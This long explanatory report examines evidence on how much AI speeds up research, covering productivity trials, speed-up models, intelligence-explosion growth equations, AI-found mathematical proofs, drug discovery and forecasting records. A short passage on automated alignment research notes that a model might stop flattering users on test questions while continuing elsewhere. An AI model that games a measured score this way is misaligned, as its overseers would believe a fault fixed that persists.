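Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual people vary widely, partly because AI has changed so quickly. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Compared with the predictions, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

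The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

METR started a larger trial, which had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by the time of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). But *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study* (2026) reports that developers increasingly avoided tasks on which they might have to work without AI. This made AI's usefulness harder to measure, and it is another reason to think that the trial's estimated speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low.

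METR has also used surveys, which METR (2026) calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. METR asked people separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. The difference matters because someone who builds a website ten times faster with AI might never have bothered to build it without AI.

Staff at Anthropic report much larger productivity gains from AI than most people do. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic published an earlier figure of 4 times, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what exactly the question had been and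 how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and wording.

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that its models, supervised by people, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The models' share of the work's value may also be lower than 26%, since people are likely to hand over the easiest parts first.

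Code is easier to count. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's figure that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the rest. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's speed-up is then

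$$U = M^{c} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $c$ is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding.

The model assumes that $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. If $\sigma$ is low, extra code is of little use until a researcher has also done more thinking and experimenting. But changing $\sigma$ hardly affects Kwa's answer, because with a low $\sigma$ researchers would spend less time coding. AI must then have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code, which would free a lot of time for their other work.

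The stability is a coincidence and occurs only when the increase in code is close to eightfold. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day by the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. With that increase, the same formulas give a wide range of answers.

| $\sigma$ between code and other work | Speed-up implied by 8 times the code | Speed-up implied by 45 times the code |
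|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

Counting lines of code also overstates useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. People also write more programs they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

Kwa's estimate for the eightfold increase drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with high-stakes code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job. His central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Nobody has made similar corrections for the 45-fold increase, which probably includes a larger share of unneeded code.

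### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than that, because they still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives researchers' labor a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With no extra computing power, research goes $2.8^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times as fast. Researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

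Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubling and gets a much larger number. AI models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. METR found that training compute wasn't growing any faster than before, so the extra progress must have come from methods. If methods used to provide a share $w$ of all progress, they now have to improve

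$$1 + \frac{1}{w}$$

times as fast for the overall pace to double. This is 3 times if methods provided half of the progress, and 2.5 times if they provided two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Finding methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and there is no extra computing power, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so doubling or tripling the pace of methods requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

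This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are uncertain. The calculation greatly magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same steps give a researcher speed-up of 2 to 3 before the final adjustment. So Cotra's 10 and Kwa's 2.5 are less contradictory than they look. They also refer to different months, and Anthropic's models improved a lot between them.

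### When progress feeds on itself

AI could make progress twice as fast without the pace ever rising further. For the speed-up to keep growing, each improvement has to produce enough extra research to make up for the next one being harder to find. The growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole also works for AI software:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

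Here $A$ is software efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. As before, $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work, and $\beta$ for improvements getting harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates only if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

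The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda/\beta$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times | About 10 years |

In the first row, the pace of progress only doubles while the software becomes about a thousand times as efficient, which takes ten doublings. So growth need not be very explosive once the ratio passes 1, though people often talk as if everything changes at that point.

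A sudden increase in research effort could matter more. If automated researchers multiplied total effort by 20 at the start, progress would immediately become $20^{0.6} \approx 6$ times as fast. Even with the slowing loop in the last row, ten doublings would then take about 20 months. So a loop that can't sustain itself could still produce several years of progress in one year, and adding chips would keep it from slowing indefinitely.

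The first row also implies that the software would become infinitely efficient after about seven and a half years, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, finds that this kind of growth would require the time to go once around the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks, growth can be faster than exponential for a while but can't reach infinity. The paper concludes that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

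Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in detail in 2025 that growth could accelerate on a fixed number of chips. They relied on historical estimates of $\lambda/\beta$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort had doubled every year for a long time while efficiency tripled every year, this ratio would be $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$. Some of the evidence, especially from computer vision, suggests a ratio above 1.

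However, computing power for experiments grew over the same years. If some of the improvement came from running more experiments, crediting all of it to researchers makes the estimated ratio too high. Automated researchers working with a fixed number of chips wouldn't benefit from such growth.

### The computing bottleneck

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Economists often describe two inputs of equal importance with the formula

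$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $L$ is research labor, $K$ is computing power for experiments and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing. All three quantities start at 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed, the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

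Ten times as much research labor raises output to 1.8 times its original level, and a million times as much raises it to just under 2 times. Even unlimited labor can at most double output. Other values of $\sigma$ give very different limits.

| $\sigma$ between labor and computing | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
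| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | No limit |

With ten times the labor, a $\sigma$ of 0.7 and a $\sigma$ of 1 give fairly similar results. But with unlimited labor, a $\sigma$ of 0.7 allows at most a fivefold increase, while a $\sigma$ of 1 sets no limit. Evidence from companies that have made their researchers only a few times faster is therefore a weak guide to what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

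Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ using data from four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When they used total computing power for research, they got about 2.6, which would mean there is no lasting bottleneck. But the leading models grew so much over those years that a full-size experiment came to need far more computing power. When they allowed for this, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more computing power. The two estimates are at opposite ends of the table, and four companies provide too little data to choose between them.

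METR's study gives some reason to reject the lowest values of $\sigma$. If AI is making methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, $\sigma$ can't be 0.5 in this model, because output could then never more than double. At 0.7, researchers would have to be 12 to 26 times as fast, and Anthropic's staff report being 12 times as fast. But this reasoning holds only if METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause. If Imas and Garicano are right that other inputs explain much of the acceleration, a severe bottleneck could still be ahead.

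Scarce computing power also makes it harder for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, labor and computing have equal weight, and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only about 40%, and $\lambda/\beta$ must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. In the example with a ratio of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.15 times as long as the last, instead of 0.93 times as long.

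Better methods might remove most of this obstacle. If researchers can run the same experiment with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold goes back to 1. This works for experiments on small models, but less well if researchers have to test each idea on the largest models, which keep growing. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about how well small experiments predict results in large models, and AI companies know far more about that than they publish.

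Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength is measured relative to the threshold in the growth equation, where 1 is enough, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. This is far lower than Eth and Davidson's evidence suggests, but they were considering AI that does all the research. People still do much of it today, so the loop could be weak now and become much stronger after full automation.

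Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI and Google have. His estimate may therefore miss the company with the best evidence of a speed-up. The estimate would be much more credible if Anthropic's index kept rising by about 29 points a year through 2027, or rose more slowly, while the company's models took over more of the research. If the index rose much faster than that without a faster increase in chips, staff or other spending, and agents improved as quickly on real research tasks, it would be hard to deny that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

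## How much of research can AI already do, and what still holds it back?

AI companies keep most of their research secret, so outsiders can rarely tell which parts AI did. Mathematics is easier to judge, because the companies have published proofs along with some account of how people and AI found them. A research project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, forming an idea about how to answer it, carrying out the idea, checking the result and explaining it. In the best-known results of autumn 2026, AI did almost all the detailed work and supplied many of the ideas. People chose the questions and are still trying to understand some of the answers.

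### Who did what in four famous results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how some 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and other groups to prove the opposite.

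The staff also posed some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents settled one, about fluids without internal friction, in around 50 hours. This convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other prize problems and showed them the solution to the easier question. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect each group's best insights and pass them on. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

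Much of the strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each well behaved by itself, into a solution that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the frictionless equations, but combining the layers made the outside force too rough to meet the prize's conditions. AI appears to have found how to keep the force smooth. Specialists had not managed this, but it was a well-defined problem within a plan that people had already made.

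The search was also expensive. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. That would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year, though there is no reason to think they would have solved the problem in that time.

AI seems to have needed less help to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and has to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow,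 gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as roughly

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$. But it shrinks so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is still slightly above 1 for 1,000 variables, and trying every choice would be faster. The result matters mainly because so many other results assumed the hypothesis.

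Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. The company labeled the paper as mainly AI-generated and listed human understanding of it as "some parts".

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had pointed out a consequence for a general model of computation. Fortnow explained that the algorithm gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. These groups must also ensure that earlier researchers get credit for ideas the AI used,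 according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as possible, was more of a partnership. Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for six weeks. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in them. He based his description of them on an AI-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

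It is hard to tell how much the proof needed a mathematician of Alpöge's ability. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt in August, when a staff member simply challenged Claude to try the problem. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude couldn't prove this, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge and Claude had a complete proof about three months later. Claude may have improved a lot in that time, so comparing the two attempts can't show how much Alpöge added.

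The invariant subspace problem needed the least help of the four. If someone rotates a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions, and mathematicians wanted to know whether every operation of a certain kind on it similarly keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. In December 2026 an internal Claude model found an operation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

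Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, and the proof passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, so a counterexample that only applied to that class would not have been a new result.

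| Result | Question | Main idea | Detailed work | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | People | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, completed by AI | AI | Lean | AI and OpenAI's staff at first |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | People | AI | AI | Lean and outside experts | Outside experts, within days |
| Riemann hypothesis | People | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean and outside experts | Hardly begun |
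| Invariant subspace problem | People | Claude | Claude | Proof checkers and Anthropic's researchers | Claude and Anthropic's researchers |

People supplied all four questions, but this is only weak evidence about whether AI could have. The questions were all famous, and an AI company that wants attention has an obvious reason to pick famous problems. Finding a new question that other people will care about in ten years is much harder, and nobody asked AI to do that in these projects.

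The table also leaves out failures. OpenAI began that week in September with all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. The agents used about 130 billion of their 300 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and the rest, more than half, on other problems.

Checking results is the part of research that has changed the most. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a 70-page proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to calculate a certain quantity from a grid of numbers. Anthropic wrote in its notes on the proof that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

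AI is further behind at explaining. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says he doesn't yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer has checked it much more strictly than he would, so he thinks it will very probably satisfy him too, but he still has to work through it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls a similar experience from long before AI could prove anything. As a new graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult handwritten proof, but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

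AI is already doing some of this work too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A short formal proof can still be baffling, but people have much less to work through. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said AI would probably do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further". Paturi and the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams were more hopeful, and both would still encourage students to enter the field.

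### Why clear success criteria matter

AI does equally well on smaller problems if they are precise enough. Chandra and colleagues (*TheoPhysEval*, October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. The graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions, so the experts seem to have made more errors than Astra.

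This is a long way from the 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed for its researchers in October. The work is different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a large part of the gap probably comes from how well people had defined the tasks. Someone had already defined each physics problem, made sure it had an answer and removed anything irrelevant. OpenAI's researchers often gave agents vague requests, and the agents also had to deal with broken software.

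Clear criteria help even more when an AI can make many attempts. Suppose each of its ideas has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem. If it tries 5,000 ideas, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

On average, five of the 5,000 ideas will be good, so the usefulness of the search depends on how well someone can pick them out.

| How the ideas are judged | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted |
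|---|---|---|
| Proof checker that makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 |
| Test that wrongly passes 1% of bad ideas | 5 | 50 |
| Judge who is right 77% of the time | About 4 | 1,149 |
| Judge who is right 60% of the time | 3 | 1,998 |

A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, so an AI can be wrong 999 times out of 1,000 and still solve the problem. At that success rate, a test that wrongly passes only 1% of bad ideas leaves about ten bad ones for every good one. The Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude disproved in July 2026, suited this kind of search very well because their counterexample was a single formula that anyone could check. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, said it "tells us essentially nothing" and was just the kind of thing he would expect AI to find.

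The last two rows of the table use scores from a test of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Choosing between two proposals is easier to score than accepting or rejecting thousands, so the table is only a rough illustration.

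It shows that human judgment would be hopeless at this kind of search too. Good researchers succeed because they start with better ideas. If one idea in five is good, almost half the ideas chosen by a judge who is right 77% of the time will be good, compared with about a quarter for a judge who is right 60% of the time.

The best model's 60% may also be partly luck. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the highest of several models' scores is more likely to be a lucky one. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Those models are much better than their predecessors at many other things, so progress on checkable problems doesn't seem to have brought much progress in this sort of judgment yet.

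However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks for it. In the physics test, people could redo a disputed calculation and discover that Astra was right. But to settle a dispute about two research proposals, they would have to carry out both, and even then they might disagree about which was more useful.

AI did much better at safety research when it could measure its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So AI can come up with good research ideas, at least when it can use a score to see which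 ones work.

But people had already done an important part of the research. They had noticed that models flatter their users, decided that this was a problem and found a way to measure it. A model might stop flattering people on the test questions but keep doing it elsewhere, and the score wouldn't show this. Someone has to keep checking whether the score still measures what they care about, and *TASTE* gives little reason to trust current models with that.

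### Research that depends on experiments

In biology, chemistry and medicine, even a clear question may take years to answer. The best recent examples show AI speeding up the work done on computers. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 2026) reported that in just under four weeks, Claude had sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules by a factor of about four on average. Scientists use such programs to design proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and block or activate it.

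Anthropic had earlier let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. A fourfold speed-up could cut that to around $2,500, if all the money went on running these programs. But nobody knows whether a designed protein works until a laboratory makes and tests it. Anthropic is therefore co-sponsoring a competition in which a laboratory will test more than 5,000 designs.

A few drugs designed with AI have reached clinical trials. Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose both the molecule and its target in the body. The trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and a drug needs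 larger and longer trials before doctors can rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that trials can take 10 to 15 years.

Computer scientists have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, known as Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of a project becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. If AI makes 70% of a project 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 3.3 times faster, because the other 30% takes as long as ever.

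| Share of the project that AI speeds up | That share is 4 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 50 | 100 |

If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, AI that makes the first stage 100 times faster shortens the whole project from 12 years to just over eight. Even better AI for the first stage could then save only about two more weeks.

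The formula describes the time one project takes, but research also speeds up when fewer projects fail. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took just as long. For patients as a whole, this could matter more than saving four years at the start.

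AI might also speed up the slow part. If it made the remaining 30% of the earlier project three times as fast, the whole project would be about nine times as fast, instead of 3.3 times. How much AI can speed up the slow part depends heavily on the field.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Suppose one in 100 protein designs works, and a simulation can reject 90% of the bad ones without losing any good ones. Out of 5,000 designs, the laboratory would need to test only 545. But researchers usually need many experiments to find out whether a simulation is accurate, so simulation is most useful for things people have already measured well and least useful for unexpected discoveries.

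Robots can work around the clock, which gives them about four times the hours of a person working 40 hours a week. They can also run many experiments at once. If one compound out of 1,024 kills a certain bacterium and each test takes a week, a biologist could find it in ten weeks by testing a mixture of half the remaining compounds each time, as long as the compounds don't interfere with one another. A robot that tested all 1,024 separately at once would finish in one week but need far more material. A laboratory that could do both could choose whether to save material or time, but each test would still take a week because neither method makes the bacteria grow faster.

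Some clinical trials could finish sooner if they enrolled more patients. A trial of a heart drug may have to continue until about 100 patients have had heart attacks. If 2% of patients have one each year, this takes five years with 1,000 patients and one year with 5,000. AI could help find the extra patients and handle their records. However, a one-year trial can't show what a drug does in the fifth year of use, and a larger trial would expose more patients to a drug that might turn out to be harmful.

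Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. This can save years, but the early measurement can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. AI might get better at predicting which early measurements to trust, but researchers would still need to check its predictions against the final outcomes until they had a good record. For a treatment meant to prevent dementia 20 years later, that could take most of a researcher's career.

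## Whose forecasts have held up?

Forecasters have a mixed record of predicting AI progress. In the 1960s, several founders of AI research wrongly expected general AI during their own careers. Since 2024, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. Nobody has a track record on general AI itself, so readers can judge forecasters only by how well they predicted other things.

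### Early predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky said he had been misquoted, but in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't arrive in the twentieth century either. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists failed predictions from every decade since the 1950s, though none from the late 1970s or early 1980s.

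Some forecasts missed by much more than others. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The archive marks this as wrong because the thirty years ended in 2023. But if superintelligence arrives in 2028, Vinge's forecast will have been off by five years, which would be very good for a forecast of that length.

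A long list of failed forecasts is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. Suppose people in every decade say it is twenty years away, and it arrives in 2035. Everyone who said so before 2015 will have been wrong, but they would also have been wrong if it arrived in 2300. The list also leaves out people who expected too little progress.

The failures show that an expert's confidence is worth little by itself. Simon had seen programs prove theorems in logic, but he had no measurements of how fast such programs were getting better at anything else. Forecasters now have several, although they still guess at many of the numbers in their models. The machine that beat the world chess champion could only play chess, though many people had assumed that any machine able to do so would be generally intelligent. Today's results in mathematics could mislead people in the same way, but the models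 that produce them can also write software and answer medical questions.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a fairer picture than famous quotations. An early one, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The largest regular survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading venues, now six. It keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk aren't especially likely to reply, and it pays those who take part. Each person gets a random selection of questions. Some, for instance, name the year by which they see a 50% chance of an event, while others give their probability for a particular year.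 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted.

The main survey question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", according to the full wording in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Other respondents instead estimate when machines could take over every occupation. The figures below come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

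| Survey | Every task: median date | Every occupation: median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. But in the latest survey it was 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the later date also requires economic deployment, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the question was about what machines could do. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of simple, well-defined work when they read "task", but of whole jobs such as surgeon or priest when they read "occupation".

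A change of wording can move the median by half a century, so the exact year deserves little weight. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more informative, and both medians have moved earlier each time. Research is a task, so the "every task" question is also relevant to the claim that AI will replace human researchers. Taken literally, the median answer in late 2024 implied an even chance that machines would do research better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

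Turning thousands of answers into one date also takes some judgment. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If five people give general AI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the average is 41% and the median is 20%. An analyst could reasonably report either as what researchers think.

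Only 10% of those invited to the December 2024 survey answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of their staff. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often in 2023 and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

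The worst miss was on mathematics. The median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, as Todd reports. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. When he did so in July 2025, Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

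The survey's forecast for this breakthrough was 12 years later than its forecast for machines that are better than people at every task. The two forecasts can be consistent, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them can solve. But the gap suggests that researchers expected AI to do most ordinary work before it solved famous open problems, and the opposite happened. They misjudged the order as well as the speed, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI will reach everything else 28 years early too.

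### Experts, superforecasters and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a newer project from the Forecasting Research Institute that lets researchers compare different kinds of forecaster on the same questions. The panel answers new questions every month. It includes computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy groups, superforecasters and members of the public.

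The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the early questions, according to Portfolio. For example, experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the AI companies.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public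 by 0.07.

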